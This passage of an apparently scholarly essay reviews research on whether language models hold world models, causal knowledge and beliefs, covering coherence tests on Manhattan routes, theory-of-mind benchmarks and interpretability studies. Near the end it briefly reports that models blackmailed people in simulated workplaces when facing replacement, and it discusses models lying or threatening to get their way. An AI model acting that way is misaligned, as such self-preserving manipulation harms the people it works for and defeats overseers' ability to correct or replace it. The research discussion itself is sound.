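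Memorisation could also explain these results, because many web pages list colour names beside their RGB values. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the test with the whole colour space rotated, so that each name had unfamiliar numbers but similar colours still had similar numbers. They also rotated the grids, so that "left" and "right" no longer had their usual places. A memorised list would not help with these rotated versions, but knowing how the colours or directions are related would. GPT-3 quickly picked up the rotated directions from the examples. This is good evidence that it used relations among the concepts, though Patel and Pavlick did not trace how it did so.

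In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether one-word colour terms that produce similar activations in a language model name colours that look similar. They studied three earlier text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and measured the similarity of colours using CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. They found a modest but statistically significant match with both of the comparison methods they used. They did not expect a perfect match, because people use colour words for much besides describing what they see.

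Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the colour and direction studies mainly under the condition on structure, but add that models seem to reason as people do when they extend such relations to new cases. Patel and Pavlick's experiments support that claim much better than Abdou and colleagues' comparison, which involves no reasoning.

### Two tests of coherence

None of these studies shows that a model's answers are all consistent with one another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised two tests of such consistency in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, and the results were much less favourable.

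They began by explaining why nearly always making legal moves is not enough to show that a model keeps track of a game. Their example is an imagined version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only long sequences of moves, in which columns start to fill up, reveal that it has no such record.

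The tests therefore compare continuations of any length. Suppose the domain has a finite number of states, such as positions in a game or street corners in a city, and let L(*q*) be the set of all continuations that are legal from state *q*. By a theorem of John Myhill and Anil Nerode, two states that are really distinct always differ in their legal continuations:

if *q*₁ ≠ *q*₂, then L(*q*₁) ≠ L(*q*₂)

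A model with an accurate picture of the domain should therefore accept the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. When two routes lead to different states, the model should correctly identify which continuations to accept after one but reject after the other. They call this distinction.

### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models they had trained on directions for taxi rides. They took the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". One model was trained only on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

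The models did very well by ordinary standards. Given a new pair of start and end points, they produced a valid route at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases. The models did less well on the two tests.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction | Valid trips with 10% random detours |
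|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The compression test compares pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Its score is the proportion of pairs for which the model accepted the same continuations after both routes. The distinction test uses the shortest continuations that are legal from one place but not from another, and its score is the proportion that the model classified correctly. Even the model trained on random walks failed half the compression tests. It passed all of them when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, so its inconsistencies appeared further along the route.

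Vafa and colleagues wrote a program to draw the street map implied by the models' routes. The program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise continue. Its map for the model trained on random walks included streets that no city could have, such as one labelled north-west that headed east, and many that would need flyovers to cross other streets. Occasional errors by a model with a good map would not explain this, because when Vafa and colleagues put random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

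The detour results in the last column of the table show a practical consequence. At random moments during a trip, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, as if a street were closed. When 1% of turns were detours, the model trained on shortest routes produced valid trips 69% of the time, down from 99% without detours. The model trained on random walks completed 74% of trips when 75% of turns were detours.

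These results need careful interpretation, partly because the compression test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled up to 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single mismatch as failure. They set the threshold for "accepting" a turn at a probability of 1%. They also checked other thresholds, but a turn's probability can still be just above the threshold after one route and just below it after another. A model that has seen only efficient routes has also had little chance to learn which inefficient turns are legal. Balogh and Jelasity note the same problem in chess, where a model trained on good games cannot easily tell an illegal move from a bad one.

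The training data made a large difference. Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained. The model trained on random games scored almost perfectly (0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction), and detours hardly affected it. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction. So the failures in Manhattan are not a general limit of this type of network. They are more worrying for models that learn from purposeful human behaviour, which most text records.

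Large language models did poorly on a version of the tests that used seating puzzles. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C" narrow down the arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a full set of statements. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it gave the same verdicts on further statements for both sets only 21% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are poor evidence about current ones.

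Balogh and Jelasity wanted a test of coherence that does not need a probability threshold, so they had an opponent play chess against their models. The opponent made only legal moves but chose those most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, it drew an illegal reply in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. When the opponent instead chose moves to make the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible, it drew an illegal reply in only 54% of games. This fits their earlier conclusion that most of their models make little use of the board state that the probe decodes.

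### Planets and two ways to predict them

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the 2025 study in which Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello models on new tasks, also included a test from physics. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with R² above 0.9999. They then retrained it to output the force on a planet, which by Newton's law depends on the two masses and the distance between the bodies:

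F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The network predicted forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula to fit its predictions, they got a different, meaningless one for each sample of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law. The researchers concluded that the network had pieced together separate rules of thumb rather than one law.

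Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in February 2026 with *From Kepler to Newton*, which traced part of the failure to how the earlier study had turned positions into tokens. That study had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. Even after training, a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud in the network's internal coordinates. Without accurate distances, the network was unlikely to learn a force that depends on distance.

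Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. The networks encoded different information depending on how many past positions they received. When a network received 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions.

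The reply changes how to read the earlier result, because a network without Newton's law may still have a coherent picture of orbits, as Kepler did. But Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own networks, not in the one that Vafa and colleagues had tested. They also used only probes, and did not edit the codes for force or ellipse to see whether the predictions changed, or retrain the networks on new tasks. The code for force is also less surprising than it sounds. The last two positions and the acceleration nearly determine the next position, so a network that sees only two positions can hardly predict well without computing something equivalent to the force.

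### When a match counts as representation

In most of the favourable findings, relations among a model's internal states match relations among places, dates or colours. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that such a match is not enough for representation. Williams shares Goldstein and Levinstein's concern that one structure can match several domains. For example, distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog's brain does not represent asteroids.

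For language models, a less far-fetched rival is that the model's states might match the statistics of place names, and match the places only as a by-product. The way people use words already reflects the world to some extent. People write about Lyon and Marseille in similar contexts, and "turquoise" appears near different words than "olive" does. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, cite evidence that word co-occurrence statistics are enough to recover some properties of geographical maps.

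Williams holds that a match between internal and external relations grounds content only if the system exploits it, which requires two things. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relevant relations among the internal states, which is the condition of causal efficacy applied to relations. Second, the system's success at its tasks must depend on how closely the internal relations match the external ones. The standard example is the cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to particular places. Connections between these cells match the layout of the rat's surroundings, and according to several models of navigation, the rat finds short routes because of this match.

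The second requirement raises the question of what a language model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to give the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams argues that the task depends on how the model was trained. A model trained only on next-token prediction has the task of predicting text, while further training on human ratings can give it the task of getting the facts right. He allows that a model trained only on prediction might still exploit a match with the world to predict text.

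Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on geometry that matches the real world or geometry that matches word statistics. Researchers would adjust the model's internal geometry to fit the facts more closely, then adjust it to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance. They would need cases where the two differ. For example, writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, although Canberra is the capital. The closest study so far, which Williams discusses, is by Chen and colleagues in 2023. They changed a model's activations for a city so that the coordinates read by a probe moved away from the true ones, and the model became significantly worse at naming the city's country. This result meets the sensitivity requirement fairly well, but Chen and colleagues did not try the corresponding change for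 word statistics.

By this standard, Abdou and colleagues' result on colour is the weakest, since they found only a modest match and did not test whether the models use it. Gurnee and Tegmark's is somewhat stronger because changing the time unit changed the predicted decade, but this shows sensitivity to one state, not to relations among many. Patel and Pavlick did not look inside GPT-3, yet their experiment comes closest to meeting the second requirement. In a rotated colour space, the model can succeed on new colours only by relying on relations that match those among the colours. The two standards of success also agree here, since the correct answer is the natural way to continue the examples. GPT-3 may well have learned these relations from how people use colour words, but the relations helped it in this task only insofar as they matched those among the colours.

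The Manhattan study can be read in the same way. The model whose routes best fitted a single map also handled detours best, as one would expect if success depended on that fit. But that model was trained on random walks, which contain the kind of odd turn that a detour forces, so its training may have prepared it better for detours. Editing the models' internal representations of position could help to separate these explanations.

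### Would people pass?

Human mental maps are imperfect, and it would be strange to require a standard that people fail as a condition for having beliefs. Gatti and colleagues cite evidence that people finding their way rely heavily on associations rather than on distances and angles. Many people know the way from home to the station and from the station to the library but can't say in which direction the library lies from home. Few residents of Manhattan could say which of 30 long sequences of turns are possible from a given corner, yet we still explain where they walk by what they believe about the streets.

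A low compression score does not by itself show that a model lacks beliefs about places. The kind of mistake it makes matters more. Someone with a poor map of Manhattan who knows which corner she is at may be wrong about that corner, but she will normally make the same errors however she got there. We would expect this if her belief about where she is guides her choices. The models' predictions, by contrast, often changed with the route, even though a probe could usually identify the intersection from their activations.

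People sometimes do this too. A visitor who enters a familiar square from an unfamiliar side may take it for a new place and set off in the wrong direction. We explain her mistake by saying that she has two ideas of one square and hasn't connected them. We would have to give the same explanation very often to describe the models this way. The model trained on shortest routes failed nine in ten compression tests, so saying that it believes it is at a particular corner explains little. Attributing a belief about the current position works much better for the model trained on random Othello games, which nearly always accepted the same continuations from the same board.

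## Causal reasoning about tools and other people's beliefs

Causal reasoning is judging what difference a change in one factor would make. Someone who knows where everything in a kitchen is still can't clean up a spill unless she also knows what soaks up water. Fodor's example of wanting P and bringing about Q depends on causal reasoning, because a person who takes an umbrella to stay dry has a belief about what keeps people dry. Goldstein and Levinstein doubted that Othello could test a grasp of physical causes, so they looked for better evidence in other studies, including one about household tools.

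### What makes something a mop

In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave both language models the materials that Sergio Chaigneau and colleagues had used to test people in a 2004 study. That study proposed HIPE, a theory that people use a small causal model to judge whether something counts as a mop, a pencil or a whistle. The four factors in this causal model are the object's design history, its physical structure, the user's goal and the user's action.

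In the basic mop story, Jane wants to wipe up a spill on the kitchen floor, so she attaches a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick. Later John is looking for something to wipe up a spill, finds Jane's object, and presses the cloth against the water. Four other versions of the story each compromise one factor.

| Factor | Distance from the outcome | What changes in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Design history | remote | The cloth gets stuck to the stick by accident while Jane clears the attic |
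| Goal | remote | John is looking for food and picks up the object absent-mindedly |
| Structure | near | The object has plastic bags instead of cloth |
| Action | near | John presses the bare wooden end against the water |

HIPE theory implies that the near causes should "screen off" the remote ones. Once we know what the object is made of, it matters little to the outcome why it exists:

P(water wiped up | structure, history) ≈ P(water wiped up | structure)

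Cloth attached to a stick soaks up water just as well if it was attached by accident. A flaw in the object's structure should therefore lower people's ratings more than a flaw in its history, and a flaw in the action should lower them more than a flaw in the goal. Chaigneau and colleagues had found this pattern when they asked people to rate whether John probably wiped up the spill, whether the story illustrated what a mop is for, and whether "mop" was the right word.

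GPT-4's answers closely resembled people's. The rank correlation between them, which would be 1 if both had put all the stories in the same order, was 0.88 when GPT-4 answered yes or no and 0.92 when it used the same seven-point scale as people. For both GPT-4 and people, structure mattered far more than anything else, including the action, when the question was whether to call the object a mop. The theory had not predicted this. In a second experiment, spoiling both remote factors lowered GPT-4's ratings more than spoiling either alone, as it had with people.

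GPT-3 did worse, with near causes outweighing the corresponding remote ones in only three or four of six comparisons, depending on how it answered. Yet it answered 13 of 15 simple questions about the same tools correctly, for instance answering that a mop made of unabsorbent material would not work. A model can evidently answer such questions correctly without showing the pattern that HIPE theory describes.

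### Does GPT-4 have a causal model?

Musker and Pavlick found evidence that GPT-4 encodes the structure that HIPE theory describes, but they hesitated to conclude that it processes the stories as people do. Psychologists usually assume that people pass such tests because their concepts are grounded in a physical world where they pursue goals. Musker and Pavlick argued that if a model without this grounding also passes, the tests may not be evidence of grounding in people either.

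In their preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein took a more favourable view. They accepted that answers to stories are limited evidence on their own. But because other researchers had already found world models inside language models, Goldstein and Levinstein thought GPT-4's answers could "potentially be interpreted as revealing inner causal models" of tools.

Musker and Pavlick's caution seems right. The internal evidence came from other systems, such as Othello-GPT and Llama-2, and mostly concerned the state of a board or the location of cities. This evidence makes it more likely that GPT-4's answers depend on some internal representation of the objects in the story, but it doesn't show that this representation has separate parts for history, structure, goal and action, connected as HIPE theory requires. A better test would be to find the internal states that represent Jane's intention and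 the cloth, and change each one. If GPT-4 uses the causal model, changing the intention should affect its answers little when the story describes the object, and more when it doesn't. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so outside researchers can't run this test on it.

The task also requires less than the definition of causal reasoning suggests. Each story describes what happened, and GPT-4 never had to work out what would have happened if Jane had used plastic. The experimenters made that comparison themselves, using its answers to the different versions. Separate facts, such as that plastic bags don't absorb water, could produce much of the pattern, though these facts are still causal knowledge, and GPT-4 applied them to odd, improvised objects. Like the tests with colours and directions, the experiment is good evidence against the crudest kind of word association, since "spill" and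 "kitchen floor" occur in the spoiled versions too.

### Having beliefs and attributing them

In the revised version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein label Fodor's condition "folk-psychological reasoning". The phrase is ambiguous. It can mean reasoning from one's own beliefs and desires, as a thirsty woman does when she goes to the tap because she believes it works, or reasoning about someone else's, as a man does when he watches her and concludes that she is thirsty. Fodor's condition requires only the first. Psychologists call the second ability a theory of mind, and most experiments on "beliefs" in language models test for it.

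Young children can have beliefs and still fail tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. In the early 1980s, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about Maxi, who leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. None of the three-year-olds in the study correctly answered that Maxi would look in the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. But three-year-olds do have beliefs about where chocolate is, and act on them. A language model could also have beliefs even if it failed every test of this kind.

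Passing these tests is also limited evidence that a model itself acts on beliefs. An ornithologist can predict when storks will fly south without migrating, and a model could similarly have learned that people act on their beliefs even if nothing in the model works that way. *MuSeToM*, a 2026 benchmark, makes a similar distinction. It tests whether models can judge when another agent should change a belief, whereas the earlier benchmark Belief-R tests whether models revise their own conclusions.

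Attributing beliefs to others can still be some evidence that a model has beliefs itself. Suppose a model concludes that Maxi didn't see the chocolate move, so he still thinks it is in the blue cupboard and will therefore look there. If the internal state with each of these contents causes the next, the model is making a multi-step inference about Maxi, and its states are plausibly beliefs about him. Reasoning about chess or geography would provide the same kind of evidence, and the fact that the subject here is a mind doesn't make the evidence stronger.

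### False-belief stories

Stories like Maxi's became a standard test for language models in 2023. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3.5 often failed after minor changes that should not have made the stories harder. Both results concern old models and left open how success depends on a model's size and the question's wording.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) addressed both issues in a test of 17 open-weight models. The test used 192 versions of 12 stories in which a second character moves an object. The main character is away during the move in half of the versions, which leaves her with a false belief, and watches it in the other half, so her belief is true. The final sentence began either "She thinks the book is in the…" or "She goes to get the book from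 the…", and the researchers checked which of the two places the model gave a higher probability.

A model that understands belief should do well on every version. The results for OLMo 2, whose training data is public, were very different. The OLMo 2 models tested had completed only the first phase of training.

| Size of OLMo 2 (weights) | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
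|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

Testing only false beliefs with the word "thinks" would overstate the 13-billion-parameter model's ability to track beliefs. It does very well on those tests, but when the character has watched someone move the book, it usually completes "She thinks the book is in the…" with the old location. Across all 17 models, larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones.

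Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" is partly responsible. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store will normally say that Alex "knows" it, so saying that Alex "thinks" it hints that Alex may be wrong. A model could learn from text to follow "thinks" with something false. To test this, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations for the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of stories, then added that average to its activations for other stories. In stories with "goes to get", this improved the model's answers about false beliefs and worsened its answers about true beliefs, as they had expected.

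This is association in Fodor's sense, as opposed to inference, because the word favours one answer whatever the character has seen. The researchers conclude only that the association interferes with the models' reasoning about belief, not that the models do no such reasoning. People show a milder form of the same bias. The method may also be unfair to the models in the sample that were further trained to reason step by step, since it scores the next words directly without letting the models write out their reasoning first.

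Stronger models do better on false-belief tests. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that frontier models now often pass short tests but still score below people on harder ones, which have more characters, longer chains of events and dialogue. It also found that scores rose substantially when separate software worked out and tracked the events in each story for the model. Many errors on long stories may therefore come from losing track of events rather than from misunderstanding belief. A good score on these tests may likewise mainly show that a model can follow a plot.

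The puzzle of Cheryl's birthday demands more. Cheryl lists ten possible dates and tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day.

| Month | Possible days |
|---|---|
| May | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | 17, 18 |
| July | 14, 16 |
| August | 14, 15, 17 |

Albert says he doesn't know the date but is sure that Bernard doesn't either. This rules out May and June, because Bernard would have known the date at once if it were 19 May or 18 June. Bernard then says that he now knows, which rules out the 14th. Albert says that he now knows too, which rules out August, because it still has two possible days, and leaves 16 July as the answer.

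In early 2024, Fernando Perez-Cruz and Hyun Song Shin reported that GPT-4 solved Cheryl's birthday puzzle in its well-known wording but did poorly when they changed incidental details such as the names and dates. This was good evidence that GPT-4 had relied on memory, but it is a poor guide to current models, which are much better at logic. Researchers still use puzzles of this type to separate reasoning about knowledge from familiar patterns, as in *Beyond Memorization* (2026). Solving the puzzle with new names and dates would not establish a theory of mind, because general-purpose logic solvers can also find the answer, and nobody thinks they understand the characters, Albert and Bernard. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) translated the puzzle into logical formulas, and two such solvers solved it.

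### One theory or many

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that a theory of mind should be a single causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to action, not just an ability to produce correct answers one at a time. The model need not resemble the human one, but it should combine beliefs and desires systematically, apply to all sorts of situations, and support reasoning from mental states to actions and from actions to mental states.

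In the first experiment, a character, Jason, stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Walking to the basket makes sense only if Jason believes the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a simple program that took beliefs, desires and effort into account than with versions of the program that left something out.

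Muchovej and colleagues then replaced the fruit with films. The character is at a foreign festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and he has beliefs about which is a romance and which an action film. Every fruit situation has an exact film counterpart, so a general theory should give matching predictions in both settings. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. It was 0.78 when the model inferred the character's beliefs from his actions, but 0.18 when it inferred his desires.

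The third experiment tested whether GPT-4o's explanations agreed with its predictions. For example, if GPT-4o is shown Jason walking to the basket and infers that he believes the box contains only oranges, then, given that belief as a premise, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. This holds whether or not a person would have inferred the same belief. In both settings, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement that the researchers expected.

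The last result is the most damaging because it comes from comparing GPT-4o only with itself. The mismatch between fruit and films is harder to interpret, since a sensible person might be willing to walk 50 steps but not to wait an hour and a half, or the reverse. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rule-based programs and did not report how closely people's answers match across the two settings. They also tested only one model, a version from May 2024, so their expectation that others would do similarly is untested.

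The inconsistency in GPT-4o's theory of mind is evidence that its states about Jason's beliefs and desires are not connected as a person's thoughts about Jason would be. It doesn't show that GPT-4o lacks beliefs and desires of its own, and even a perfect theory of mind would not show that it has them.

### How a model keeps track of who believes what

A model's answers alone can't show whether it tracks beliefs by reasoning or by matching words. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked inside Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers, as it read very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It answered such questions correctly 95.7% of the time, and the researchers studied only the stories it got right.

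Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. By the middle layers, the activations at the word "coffee" include markers for the second character, the second object and the second drink. At the end of the question, the activations include markers for Carla and the cup, which are the second character and second object. The attention mechanism matches these with the markers at "coffee" and copies back the marker for the second drink. This marker indicates where to find the word but doesn't contain it, so later layers use it to fetch the word. Prakash and colleagues call each such step a lookback.

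Their most revealing experiment used a second story, in which Carla first fills a cup with tea and Bob then fills a bottle with water, so that the right answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers ran the model on the beer-and-coffee story but replaced the activations at its last token with those from the tea-and-water story, one layer at a time. The model should answer "tea" if these activations contained the word itself, and "beer" if they contained only a marker for the first drink, since beer is the first drink in the original story. "Beer" is the right answer to neither question. The model answered "beer" when the activations were replaced in layers 34 to about 52, and "tea" when they were replaced from layer 56 onwards. The marker therefore appears in earlier layers than the word, as the proposed mechanism requires.

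Prakash and colleagues also added sentences such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions" to their stories. If the sentence says "cannot" instead, the right answer to a question about what Carla believes Bob's bottle contains is "unknown". Copying the activations for the "can" sentence into the "cannot" story made the model name the drink instead. They inferred that a further lookback connects the watcher with what she saw, though they could not establish exactly what information it carries.

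This is much better evidence of structured processing than correct answers would be. The model handles the character, the object and the drink as separate elements that it can recombine, since a fixed link from "Carla" to "coffee" would not have produced "beer". But the stories are very simple. Each character changes a different object, so Carla may not know what is in the bottle, but she never has a false belief about it. A system could succeed by recording who did and saw what, without representing false beliefs separately from the facts.

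Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested how models separate a person's belief from reality. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. They then copied small parts of a model's activations from one example to another. One part, which they call the slot, held the colour. Changing it altered answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so the slot did not mark whether a colour was a belief or a fact. Another part, active when the model processes the question, determined which of the two the model reported. Copying this part from a question about reality into one about Anna's belief made the model answer with the real colour in its current story, not the colour from the story the activations came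 from.

The models also inferred beliefs from what a character had seen. When Steele and colleagues changed which of two painters the character had watched, the models attributed a different colour belief to her in 99% of cases. The smallest models that could do such tasks reliably had about 7 billion weights, and models with 3 billion failed.

A believer acts on her own view of the world, so that view should have a special role. In these experiments, "reality" is only one of two things a question can be about. This is weak evidence about whether the models have beliefs, because a human reader also treats "in reality the cup is red" as part of a story and doesn't act on it. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states count as beliefs. They note that they did not test whether the models predict actions from the beliefs they attribute.

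A study with longer stories suggests that the separation is fragile, at least in older models. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. In a typical story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, then a colleague swaps it for almond milk, and Noor may or may not see the swap. Probes for what the pitcher really contains were almost perfect, and accuracy reached 95% even on a model with 70 million weights. On a model that small, the probe probably relies on a shallow cue, such as which milk the story mentions last. Probes for what Noor believes reached about 80% on the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 model, and their accuracy fell when the researchers added a few random words or an irrelevant statement to the prompt, which would not normally make a person lose track of her belief.

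### Can a model learn about causes from text?

The philosopher Justin Tiehen thinks that no amount of success on these tests could show that language models have a theory of mind. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, starts from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes statistical association from causation. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, illustrate the difference. When the local church had held prayers for rain within the past month, the chance of rain on any one day was 71% higher than when it had not. The probable explanation is that drought led people to pray and also tended to come before rain. Observing prayer was a reason to expect rain, but praying would not have brought it on. In Pearl's notation, "do" marks an action that sets a variable from outside:

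P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

Records of prayer and rain can't by themselves show whether prayer causes rain or drought explains both, because the statistics could be the same either way. Pearl concludes that a system can't learn causes from such data unless it starts with some causal assumptions. Tiehen argues that language models learn only statistical associations and start with no such assumptions, so they don't understand causation. He concludes that they also lack a theory of mind, because a theory of mind is a theory of how mental states cause behaviour and one another. He then argues that they can't make assertions or requests, since he thinks both require an intention to affect what someone else believes or does.

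The premise about learning is the weakest. Pearl's point applies to statistics about prayer and rain, but a language model learns from text, which also contains reports of experiments, failed attempts, explanations and corrections. If prayer caused rain, people would have written different books, so hypotheses that fit the church records equally well would leave different traces in a large library. Most people learned that smoking causes cancer by reading or hearing about it, not by running a trial. Tiehen could reply that human readers understand such reports because they already have a concept of cause. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because Pearl's result doesn't show that a system can't acquire the concept from text. Models also get some experience of acting later in training, when their outputs bring rewards.

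Tiehen also assumes that people understand one another through a causal theory. Some philosophers and psychologists hold instead that we use our own minds to simulate other people's. Tiehen explicitly sets this alternative aside, so his conclusion depends on its being wrong.

Models nonetheless pass false-belief tests, and Tiehen suggests this is because they can read words for mental states, even though the states themselves are hidden. A child has to infer from Joanna's crying that she is in pain, but a model can read the word "pain" and learn which other words tend to accompany it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results for "thinks" fit this suggestion very well. The experiments by Prakash and colleagues and by Steele and colleagues fit it less well, because the models' answers depended on who had seen what even though the questions used the same mental words throughout. Statistics about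 words could have produced the mechanisms behind these answers during training, but those mechanisms now track characters and what they witnessed.

Finally, Tiehen predicts that a model with a theory of mind should use it constantly, by lying, pleading or making threats to get what it wants, because the ability is so useful. He found the evidence of such behaviour underwhelming, but granted that regular lies or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be far more convincing than any test score. Some evidence of this kind now exists. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies had resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces when they faced replacement, though this does not settle whether motives explain the behaviour. But an absence of manipulation would not have shown much, because a model might understand people well and have no goals that manipulation would serve, or its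 developers might have trained it not to manipulate anyone.

Tiehen concludes only that language models have no beliefs or intentions about mental states, so a model could lack a theory of mind and still believe that the cup is red. His premise about causation threatens Goldstein and Levinstein's position more than his conclusion does. A system with no grasp of causes could not believe that an umbrella would keep it dry, so it could not choose means to its ends in the way that Fodor's leading example describes.

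## Steps of reasoning traced inside a model

Someone who names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas may have reasoned that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or she may have remembered the answer from a quiz. Only the first is a multi-step inference. A language model could also reach the correct answer in either way, so researchers have looked for the intermediate steps in its activations. One of their most thorough accounts is of a small network that does only one kind of sum.

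### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again from 0, so 55 + 71, ordinarily 126, comes to 13.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do these sums. The network received two numbers and an equals sign, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 is one more than 55.

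Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network finds its answers by analysing the trained weights. The network treats each number as an angle. If a full turn is 113 steps, each step is about 3.19°, so 55 is 175.2° and 71 is 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

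The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines them using identities from school trigonometry. If *w* is the angle of one step, then

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 55 and 71, the first line gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) ≈ 0.75, which is the cosine of 41.4°. A similar identity then gives the network a score for every candidate answer *c*:

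cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. But one slow circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbors, since 12 and 14 would both score 0.998. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely therefore added up the scores from five faster circles, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. The table shows the results for three candidate answers to 55 + 71 with all five circles counted equally, as they roughly are in the network.

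| Candidate | × 14 | × 35 | × 41 | × 42 | × 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 21 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

On the first circle, 21 does almost as well as the right answer, but the other circles bring its total far below 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the prediction error by 70%. The network therefore relies on the circles, and most of the rest of its calculation is noise.

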